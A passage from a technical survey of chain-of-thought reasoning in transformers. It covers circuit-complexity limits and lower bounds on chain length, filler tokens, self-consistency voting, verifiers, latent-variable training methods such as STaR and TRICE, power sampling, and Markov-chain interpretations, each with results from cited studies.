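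He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, obtained similar results on the same version. Without a chain, networks with two, four and eight layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 instructions. Four-layer networks that wrote out every running result were right at every length tested, up to 128.

### What longer chains make possible

The same approach gives general results for chains of different lengths. In this table, $n$ is the length of the input.

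| Number of written tokens | What a network of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every task of tracking a fixed set of states, including the permutation problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because a circuit can check every possible version of it at once. If each token is one of two symbols, a chain of 10 tokens has 1,024 versions. The circuit keeps the one in which every token matches what the network would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that such chains keep the network within L, and Li and colleagues later lowered that limit to TC⁰.

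With a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input's length, the network can carry a state from one token to the next, as in the permutation example. A chain that grows with the square of the input's length lets it determine whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. Feng and colleagues also designed transformers on paper for their two exercises. A five-layer transformer can evaluate an arithmetic expression by carrying out one operation at each step and copying the rest, so that 7 × (6 − 4) + 3 becomes 7 × 2 + 3, then 14 + 3, then 17.

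The results about what chains make possible rely on idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and they modify how the network rescales its vectors. Li and colleagues show that a chain of $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates, one gate per token, but they allow a different network for each input length. Longer chains also take more computation, and one that grows with the square of the input length would need a million tokens for an input of 1,000.

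In all of these constructions, the correct next token is fixed without any use of chance, and the extra depth comes from feeding that token back into the network. In the permutation example, sampling could only replace a correct line with a wrong one. Anyone who describes reasoning as a series of random steps therefore has to treat the randomness separately from the benefit of writing the steps down.

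### How short a chain can be

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that several problems need a chain that grows at least linearly with the input. Their proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention heads each read a single position, and it does not rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. One of the problems is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the chain grew more slowly than the string, one could fix some of the bits in a way that determined the whole chain and the answer, while leaving other bits free. But changing any free bit changes the parity, so such a chain cannot work. The same bound holds for finding the middle digit of a product, finding the median of a list and deciding whether a path exists in a graph.

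Transformers trained on parity with strings of up to 500 bits succeeded when they wrote the running parity at least about every third bit, and failed when they wrote it less often. So a chain can be shorter by a constant factor, but it still has to grow with the input.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simplification, which limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. Under this limit, the paper proves that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least linearly with input size for finding a path, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, and solving a matching problem with three numbers. In experiments, the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used on these problems grew roughly linearly, and accuracy fell sharply when the token budget was too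 small.

The two simplified models give different bounds for some problems. In Amiri and colleagues' model, parity needs a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input, while in Tomlinson and colleagues' model it needs no chain. Comparing the numbers of ones and zeros needs a linear chain in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, although a single majority gate can do it. The exact bounds therefore depend on what one assumes about attention. The case for needing a linear chain is stronger for path-finding, where both models require one.

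Some problems need fewer tokens because they have less sequential structure. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to follow a series of pointers grows with the number of pointers to follow, not with the length of the input. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a similar pattern for nested questions, which a network of constant depth can answer by writing one token for each sub-question. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a logarithmic number of tokens would not be enough.

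### Filler tokens

A row of dots also makes the text longer, but it contains no intermediate results, and it gave almost no benefit in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Because the dots are the same for every question, the software can add them all in advance and process them in a single pass. The network can do useful work at those positions, but each further operation on the results must still happen in a higher layer. Dots therefore add parallel work but no sequential depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a network of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even with polynomially many dots.

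Parallel computation can help by itself. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers that used dots to solve two algorithmic tasks they could not solve by answering directly. One task was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The network can check different triples independently, so it can spread the checks over the positions of the dots.

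The models learned to use the dots only with suitable training. When the training data mixed dots with chains whose steps depended on earlier results, the dots gave no benefit on inputs of length 12 or 14. One model scored above 95% at length 10 but still reached 93% after the researchers removed nine tenths of the dots, which suggests it hardly used them.

More recent models can benefit from filler without training on the task. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with five examples in the prompt that also contained filler. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

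These gains are consistent with the theorems. A model can recall two facts in parallel, and even two steps that depend on each other fit easily into dozens of layers. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This is expected, since attention in these models covers only earlier positions, so filler placed before the question cannot be used to process it.

Filler is of limited use on problems that need many sequential steps. Amiri and colleagues proved that, for their simplified transformer to compute parity, a chain of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length, while a chain of running parities only has to grow linearly. When He and colleagues replaced the running results in the permutation task with filler, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1 in 60 expected from guessing. Researchers also replace written steps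 with filler to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

### From possible procedures to trained models

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Parity is in TC⁰, so in principle a network can solve it in one pass, but transformers struggle to learn it on long strings unless they write out the running parity. Amiri and colleagues say transformers struggle because every bit affects the answer. Weights that compute such a function have to be very precise, and ordinary training rarely reaches them.

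Training can also fail to find an easy procedure even when the model writes a chain. When He and colleagues trained networks to write only every second running result, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. Their four-layer network could track about 30 instructions in a single pass, so lack of depth cannot explain the failure. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on a version in words, in which an object goes through a series of rotations and the prompt lists the effect of each one. Looking up one rotation per line would solve the problem, but the 32-billion-parameter model, using its full chain of thought, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight.

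With suitable training data, rewarding correct answers can lead a model to the right steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a task that a network of fixed depth cannot solve in one pass if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of written steps in everyday use comes from extra depth. School word problems take only a few operations, far fewer than the number of layers in a large model. Other explanations may matter more there, such as the statistical one that Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) propose in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*. Models can also gain depth without written steps, as looped transformers do by running the same layers several times for each token.

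The theorems also do not establish that a model uses the steps as a reader would understand them. He and colleagues proved that if a model solves long sequential problems better than any shallow circuit could, its accuracy depends on the content of its chain. But that content could be in a code that no reader would recognise. For problems short enough to solve in one pass, such as the one about the cafeteria's apples, the theorems do not show whether the answer depends on the steps at all.

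## Chain of thought as a probability model over texts

The constructions that give a network extra depth treat each written token as fixed. But a model that samples its tokens can write many different chains for one question, and they may end in different answers. To reason about all of these chains at once, Dohan and colleagues proposed in *Language Model Cascades* to treat the question, the thought and the answer as random variables whose values are strings of text. A language model supplies every conditional distribution, since it can assign a probability to any thought given the question, and to any answer given the question and the thought. A thought may be a whole chain or a single step, depending on how finely one divides the text.

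They call a program built from such variables a cascade. The simplest one draws a thought given the question, then an answer given the question and the thought. Larger ones contain loops. In the cascade for selection-inference, for example, the model repeatedly picks facts from a list and derives a new fact from them, and the decision to stop is also a random variable. The programmer can fix any variable at an observed value and infer the probable values of the others. Several methods that researchers invented separately are different ways of making this inference.

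### Adding up the thoughts

For a question $Q$, a thought $T$ and an answer $A$,

$$P(A\mid Q)=\sum_T P(A\mid Q,T)\,P(T\mid Q).$$

Each term is the probability that the model writes a particular thought and then gives the answer $A$. Adding these terms is called marginalisation, and the total is the marginal probability of the answer. Like the product formula for a chain, this sum would hold even if the thoughts had no effect on the model's answer probabilities.

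The marginal probability of $A$ can differ from the probability of $A$ when the model answers without writing a thought first. If the two were always equal, writing out steps would never change a model's accuracy.

The sum has one term for each possible text, and there are far too many texts to run the network on every one, so nobody can compute it exactly. Almost all of them are gibberish and contribute a negligible amount to the total, but even the plausible ones are far too many to list. According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common shortcut in 2022 was to search for the single most probable thought and use it in place of the whole sum.

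### Three thoughts and two answers

That shortcut can fail. Suppose a model can write only three thoughts in response to a question, and only two answers, A and B, are possible. It gives A with probability 0.9 after the first thought and B with probability 0.9 after either of the others.

| Thought | Probability | Followed by A | Followed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.040 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.315 |
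| Third | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The most likely thought leads to A, and the most likely complete text, which has probability 0.36, also ends in A. But B is the more likely answer, because two different lines of reasoning lead to it. A decoder that always chose the most likely thought and then the most likely answer would give A on every run.

### Voting

Sampling gives an estimate of the marginal without listing every possible thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled several chains from a model for the same question and returned the most common answer. The share of chains that end in an answer approximates its marginal probability, and more chains give a better approximation. In the example, one sample gives B 58% of the time, a vote over 25 samples gives B about 79% of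 the time, and a vote over 101 gives B about 95% of the time.

PaLM scored 56.5% on the GSM8K word problems with greedy decoding of a single chain, and voting over 40 chains per question raised this to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, voting raised its score from 75.3% to 81.6%. Weaker models gained less. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting did not help it join the last letters of four words, where it scored 0.0% with either method, because voting cannot recover an answer that the model almost never gives.

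Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain and answer, but PaLM's GSM8K score fell to 59.9%. According to the theory, this weighting is a bad idea because likely chains already turn up more often among the samples, so the weights count their probability twice. Adjusting the weights for length made them nearly equal, and the score returned to 74.1%.

The decoder's settings affect what the vote estimates. For PaLM, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so an answer's share of the vote approximates its marginal probability under that altered distribution, not under the one the model learned.

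### When more votes make things worse

Nothing in the example fixes which answer is correct. If it is A, the same arithmetic works against the vote.

| Number of samples | Vote gives A | Vote gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Twenty-five samples almost certainly include A at least once, but the vote selects it only about one time in five. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of the general result. As the number of samples grows, the law of large numbers implies that each answer's share of the votes approaches its marginal probability, so if a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the correct one gets more votes falls to zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that accuracy over a benchmark therefore levels off at the fraction of problems whose most common answer is right.

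The number of samples the vote needs to settle depends on the gap in probability between the top two answers, which is 0.16 here. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this number grows as one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports such losses on 6.6% of all problems tested, where the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote selected a different one.

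Voting also relies on wrong answers being scattered. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to agree with one another more than incorrect ones, which holds if there are many ways to be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching a reasoning mode on and off in models without changing their weights. Across 74,944 samples from five benchmarks, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on, in all ten comparisons. Agreement among a reasoning model's chains is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. The overall harm to voting was smaller than this might suggest, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the choice among answers could matter. Weighting votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations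 of method, dataset and model, after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Verifiers and tools

A vote counts chains without examining them. A verifier, usually another trained model, judges whether a chain or a step is sound. Dohan and colleagues give each step $T_t$ a second variable $V_t$, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the step, and then condition on every step having been accepted:

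$$P(A\mid Q,V_{1:N}=1)\;\propto\;\sum_{T_{1:N}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(T_t\mid T_{1:t-1},Q)\,P(V_t=1\mid T_{1:t},Q)\right]P(A\mid T_{1:N},Q).$$

The subscript $1{:}N$ means all steps from first to last, and the sign $\propto$ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. Unlike in the plain sum, each step's probability is multiplied by the probability that the verifier accepts it. One way to sample from this distribution is to generate chains and discard any with a rejected step. Another common approach is to score several finished solutions and return the highest-scoring one.

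Suppose that A is correct in the three-thought example, and that a verifier accepts the first thought with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.32, 0.105 and 0.075, or 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15 after scaling. The probability of A is now

$$0.64\times0.9+0.21\times0.1+0.15\times0.1\approx0.61,$$

up from 0.42. A vote over samples from this new distribution would favour the correct answer. But the condition is only that the verifier accepted the steps. A verifier with the opposite preferences would push the probability of A below 0.42.

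In the same scheme, a tool's output is a variable whose value comes from outside the language model. If the model writes "23 − 20 =" and a calculator fills in the result, the calculator's distribution puts all its probability on 3, and the model's later text is conditional on that result. Later text is also conditional on any web page the model retrieves, although the page's contents may be harder to predict.

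### Twenty questions

Dohan and colleagues also ran a small experiment with twenty questions, in which LaMDA wrote the lines of both players, Alice and Bob. Alice's prompt contained a secret concept, which Bob had to guess by asking Alice yes-or-no questions. The researchers described the game as two interacting Markov chains that exchange strings until they reach an end state. That description is accurate only if the state includes the entire conversation, since the prompt for each new line contained all the earlier ones.

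They sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts at a temperature of 1, with a limit of ten questions. If Alice's reply contained the secret, the program replaced the secret with the word "concept". Their paper reports that the model solved 29% of the tasks, while its appendix lists 11 of the 40 concepts as solved, including "apple", "dinosaur" and "love". In one failed game about a television, Bob's questions moved from Monopoly to cards to money.

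The framework suggests a more ambitious method: fix Alice's final reply as "yes", coming as early as possible, and infer which questions make that outcome likely. The experiment instead only ran conversations forwards and discarded malformed ones, so it shows that a cascade can represent a dialogue, but not that probabilistic inference would improve the questions.

### Training on unobserved thoughts

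Treating thoughts as unobserved has been more useful in training, where developers often have many questions with known answers and no written reasoning. The quantity to infer is then the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each thought once the answer is known:

$$P(T\mid Q,A)=\frac{P(T\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,T)}{P(A\mid Q)}.$$

In the example, if the known answer is B, the three thoughts have posterior probabilities of 0.07, 0.54 and 0.39. For real text, the denominator is the same sum as before, which is impossible to compute. Because the model generates text from left to right, sampling directly from the posterior would also require calculating, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in the required answer.

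Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to train models with unobserved variables. It alternates between inferring the missing values with the current model and updating the model as if those values had been observed. Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR, the early method of training a model on its own successful chains, as a version of this procedure that uses random sampling. In the first stage, the model samples chains until one reaches the known answer. If none does, it receives the answer and writes a chain to justify it. In the second stage, the developers fine-tune the model on the resulting chains, and the cycle repeats. *STaR* (2022) notes that the initial model must already succeed more often than chance, which GPT-2 did not manage even on arithmetic. It also notes that questions with two possible answers yield many bad chains that reach the right answer by luck.

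Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, argue that STaR also neglects hard questions. In their analysis it approximately maximises the average probability of a correct answer, and they propose maximising the average logarithm of that probability. The two goals have related gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model:

$$\nabla P(A\mid Q)=P(A\mid Q)\,\nabla\log P(A\mid Q).$$

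The extra factor on the right shrinks the influence of questions the model seldom gets right. A question it gets right 1% of the time has almost no effect on training.

Their own method, TRICE, stores one chain for each training question. In each round the model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the correct answer. Training then makes the stored chains more probable, and a refined version of the method also makes incorrect new chains less probable. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the stored chain is replaced about once in 100 rounds, and training uses the old one until then. Updating the stored chains this way is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly changing a current sample at random.

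Phan and colleagues tested it on Google's PaLM 2-M, adjusting a set of learned vectors in front of the prompt and leaving the network's weights alone. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K:

| Training method | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | not run |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Human-written solutions | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 87.0 |

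Rejection sampling here means drawing several new chains for each question and learning from all the correct ones. The advantage of keeping old chains, as TRICE does, depends on the task. Rejection sampling, the simpler method, did best on GSM8K, but on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE scored 72.8%, against 64.6% for rejection sampling and 62.0% for STaR.

In the same study, the researchers trained a second sampler that could see the correct answer, hoping it would learn to write reasoning that led there. Instead it learned to imitate the ordinary model until the end of the chain and then insert the right answer, whatever the preceding steps implied. In one run, its text diverged from the ordinary model's by 0.61 nats, a unit of information, before the final answer and 42.5 nats in the answer itself. A chain has a high posterior probability if the model would readily write it and it ends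 correctly, whether or not it is a good argument.

### Learning to sample the posterior

Amortised inference avoids a slow search for every new question by training a model once to produce approximate posterior samples in a single run. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, did this with generative flow networks, a method that trains a model to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. They set the reward equal to the joint probability of the thought and the known answer, which is proportional to the posterior. The original language model can compute this joint probability for any thought, so training doesn't require the sum over all possible thoughts.

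Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward, and the model tends to produce only a few high-reward texts. In the three-thought example with B as the known answer, a model that only maximised reward would always write the second thought, while one that sampled from the posterior would still write the third 39% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on addition and subtraction with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model had a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the order of operations. They trained it on 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, all involving three or four numbers.

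| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Maximising reward | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Matching the posterior | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The table shows percentages of correct answers. The reward-maximising model found sequences that scored well but did not form valid calculator calls. In a second task, classifying sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective, the model sampled ten thoughts and chose the label by vote. With 20 labelled examples it reached 81.1%, against 69.1% for direct fine-tuning, but with 50 it fell slightly behind, at 87.7% against 89.7%. These were small models on narrow tasks, and later reasoning models relied mainly on reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

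### Sharpening the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour chains that it already found likely, a sampler might achieve the same effect with no training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution. They raise the probability of each complete text $x$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$P_\alpha(x)=\frac{P(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}P(x')^\alpha}.$$

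With $\alpha=4$, the value they found best, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose that a solution can open with "First", which leads to a single text with probability 0.40, or with "The", which leads to either of two texts with probability 0.30 each. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 applies the power to the probabilities of complete texts, which gives "First" a weight of $0.4^4=0.0256$ and "The" a weight of $2\times0.3^4=0.0162$, so "First" has a 61% chance. A temperature of ¼ applies the same power to the probabilities of the opening tokens, which gives weights of $0.4^4=0.0256$ and $0.6^4=0.1296$, so "First" has a 16% chance. Power sampling favours a token that leads to a few highly probable texts over one that leads to many less probable ones.

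To sample from this distribution, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It cuts the current text at a random position and has the model write a new ending. If the model writes endings at its normal temperature, the algorithm accepts the new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{P(x')}{P(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

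The method always accepts a more probable text. With $\alpha=4$, it accepts a text half as probable as the current one one time in eight. The unknown denominator cancels out of the ratio. In practice, the researchers generated the new endings at a low temperature, which requires a correction to this formula. They built up the text in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted changes per block. On competition mathematics problems, this generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

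For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, the percentages of correct answers were as follows. MATH500 contains competition problems, HumanEval programming tasks and GPQA advanced science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

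Power sampling came close to the performance of reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights. It did better on programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Sampling at a low temperature alone gave most of power sampling's improvement, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500.

The sampler has done less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to newer Qwen3 base models. On MATH-500 it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME contest it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The length of the texts may be part of the reason. On AIME, the share of outputs that ended in repetition rose from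 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favours probable text can end up producing it.

Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they kept the trained model's opening word but used the base model's top-ranked token at the later points of difference, accuracy reached only 14.7%. On these problems, then, much of the gain from training came from tokens that the base model did not rank first, and picking the base model's top-ranked token more consistently could not replace them.

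### Faster samplers and a different target

Several 2026 methods keep the power distribution but sample from it more efficiently. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a particle method to extend many partial texts in parallel. Each text has a weight that reflects how strongly the target distribution favours it, and the algorithm occasionally copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and matched or beat its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cutting and rewriting but concentrates it where the model is uncertain about the next token, because rewriting a passage in which every token is nearly certain mostly reproduces the same text.

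Others doubt that the probability of a whole text is the right thing to sharpen. In the three-thought example, raising the probabilities of the complete texts to the fourth power gives A a 58% chance and B a 42% chance, the reverse of the original totals. This happens because the most probable single text ends in A, while B's probability is split between two routes. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) instead raises the answer's marginal probability to a power. With the same exponent, this increases B's chance from 58% to 78%. In the limit of an infinite exponent, the method always returns the answer with the largest marginal probability, as would a vote over an unlimited number of samples.

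Their algorithm uses the fact that, for a whole number $K$,

$$P(A\mid Q)^K=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K}P(A\mid Q,T_i)\right],$$

where the $T_i$ are independently sampled thoughts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such samples. The model writes several chains and then a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable after many of the chains. This approximates the exact formula and avoids the need to match finished answers. Two correct programs rarely consist of the same characters, so a plain vote over programs splits.

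On the HumanEval+ programming tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 92.7% with this method, compared with 88.4% for voting and 89.0% for power sampling. On MATH-500, where answers are short and easy to compare, voting scored slightly higher, at 84.8% against 84.2%. In Arzhantsev and colleagues' tests with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens, the method took about three minutes per programming problem, and power sampling took 115. Like voting, though, the method can make an error more likely, as it would in the example if A were the correct answer.

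### Greedy decoding

All of this assumes that we can learn something important about reasoning from the distribution over texts. The main objection is that models can reason without randomness. PaLM, for example, solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues found that greedy decoding did about as well as sampling on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, the smaller Qwen3 model solved five of the 30 problems with greedy decoding and an average of three with sampling.

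A distribution can describe a model even when the decoder takes only one text from it. Greedy decoding is like placing a loaded die on the table with its most likely face up. The die has the same bias as it would if someone threw it once or a thousand times.

The description also explains results that the greedy chain alone cannot. PaLM's score rose by nearly 18 points when its answers were chosen by a vote across chains, so the distribution contained useful information that greedy decoding discarded. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text. In the example with two openings, it starts with "The", which has probability 0.60, and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although another text has probability 0.40.

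Much of the objection still holds, however. Greedy decoding can produce a chain of thought without any random draws, so "reasoning is a sequence of random draws" is false if it means that randomness produces the reasoning. The forward pass, which involves no chance, must be what makes each step a sensible continuation of the last. Sampling improves accuracy mainly when a method generates several chains and then compares or combines them.

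The probability model also does not explain how the network computes the probabilities. It does cover how the answer would change if someone altered the thought, because $P(A\mid Q,T)$ is defined for every thought, including ones the language model would never write. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether an answer depends on the written text.

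## Whether the steps form a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. Each step in the product formula for a chain of thought depends on the question and every earlier step, so whether the reasoning is a Markov chain depends on what counts as the present state. Even blackjack is a Markov chain if the state lists all the cards dealt so far.

### Choosing the state

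If the state is the whole text so far, every language model is a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) works out the details for a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a context window (the longest text the network can take in at once) of $K$ tokens. Each of the $V+V^2+\dots+V^K$ possible texts is a state. Adding a token moves the model to a new state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The forward pass gives the probability of each move.

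For a small network with two tokens and a window of three, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues could extract the complete transition kernel, the table of probabilities for each next state given the current one. For GPT-3, the table would have about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries, while the model's training text had about $5\times10^{11}$ tokens. Long texts rarely recur, so nobody could fill in such a table by counting. Calling the model a Markov chain in this sense adds little to the statement that it computes next-token probabilities from the text.

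Zekri and colleagues also proved that if generation never stops, the distribution over texts settles into one that doesn't depend on the prompt. For their small network, this took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, the distribution had not settled after a million steps. The result has little bearing on reasoning, because a chain of thought should end while it still depends on the question. Their bound on how fast the prompt's influence fades is also uninformative until the model has generated two context windows of text.

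A stronger claim is that a short summary of the text is enough. If $Z_i$ is a summary of the question and the first $i$ steps, then

$$P(S_{i+1}\mid Q,S_1,\dots,S_i)=P(S_{i+1}\mid Z_i),$$

and anyone who has $Z_i$ and the new step can work out $Z_{i+1}$ without going back to the earlier text. In the apple problem, the summary after the first step could be "3 apples, and 6 more to add". The line "23 − 20 = 3" would not be enough by itself, because the 6 appears only in the question. In the task of shuffling five objects, the summary is the current order and the instructions still to come.

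A problem can have a short summary even if the model that solves it uses much more of the text. Most theories that treat reasoning as a Markov chain define the problem so that it has such a summary. Researchers have to remove the earlier text to find out whether a model can work from the summary alone.

### Joining facts that training kept apart

Intermediate steps bring in no new data, so it is not obvious why they should improve an answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to how training text is organised. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two associations that are common in its training text.

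If $B$ carries all of the influence that $A$ has on $C$, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

This is marginalisation over a short Markov chain from $A$ to $B$ to $C$. For longer chains of this kind, Prystawski and colleagues proved that working through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly, when a model trains only on pairs of neighbouring variables and its training objective also pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities. They call the difference the reasoning gap. It arises because the best model under this objective gives a blend of the true probability and an even one for neighbours, but an even probability for variables that never appear together, whatever the true probability is.

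An invented example shows how much an intermediate step can improve an estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are yes-or-no variables, and each matches its neighbour with probability 0.9. If $A$ is yes, the true probability that $C$ is yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has learned 0.85 for each link would get 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 by going through $B$. If it estimated $C$ directly from $A$, it would get 0.5.

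To test the idea, they built Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which variables directly influence which others. Each had 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. From every network they drew a million short texts, each listing the values of a few variables close together in the diagram, and trained a small transformer on them from scratch. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same text. The transformer then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

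The transformers gave much better estimates when they wrote the values of other variables first. They did about equally well whether they chose those variables themselves or the researchers supplied the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables did not help. The benefit also depended on the training texts. When each text listed nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference. When the texts grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the models did not learn reliable links that they could combine. Direct estimates were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that had appeared together in local texts.

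A model that learned from local texts and then reasoned step by step closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that saw nearly complete lists, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction.

Random draws help in this experiment, unlike in the shuffling task. The correct estimate is a weighted average over the possible values of the intermediate variables, but each chain uses only one value per variable. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten sampled chains, and the error was high with only a few.

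The researchers generated 100 networks and used the ten in which the held-out pairs were most strongly related, because weak relationships would leave little for reasoning to recover. These networks are also much simpler than anything described in ordinary text. Although the data had a local structure, the transformers could attend to everything they had written. The experiment shows why intermediate steps help when knowledge comes in overlapping pieces, but it does not show that the model relies only on the latest step.

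### A hidden task behind the steps

A probabilistic theory of chain of thought does not have to assume a short state. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, let each step depend on all the earlier ones and on an unobserved task $\theta$:

$$z_h=F_\theta(z_0,\dots,z_{h-1},\epsilon_h).$$

Here $z_0$ is the question, $z_h$ is step $h$, and $\epsilon_h$ is random noise. Worked examples in a prompt are evidence about $\theta$, much as in the theory of Jiao and colleagues. The hidden task in one of their prompts is to double a country's telephone code, so the answer for Japan, whose code is 81, is 162. The prompt contains the line "The US has area code 1", followed by the answer 2. That example fits adding one as well as doubling, but a second example with the code 44 and the answer 88 would rule out adding one.

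Hu and colleagues proved that a perfectly pretrained model weighs the possible tasks by how probable the prompt makes them:

$$P(A\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_\theta P(A\mid Q,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{prompt}).$$

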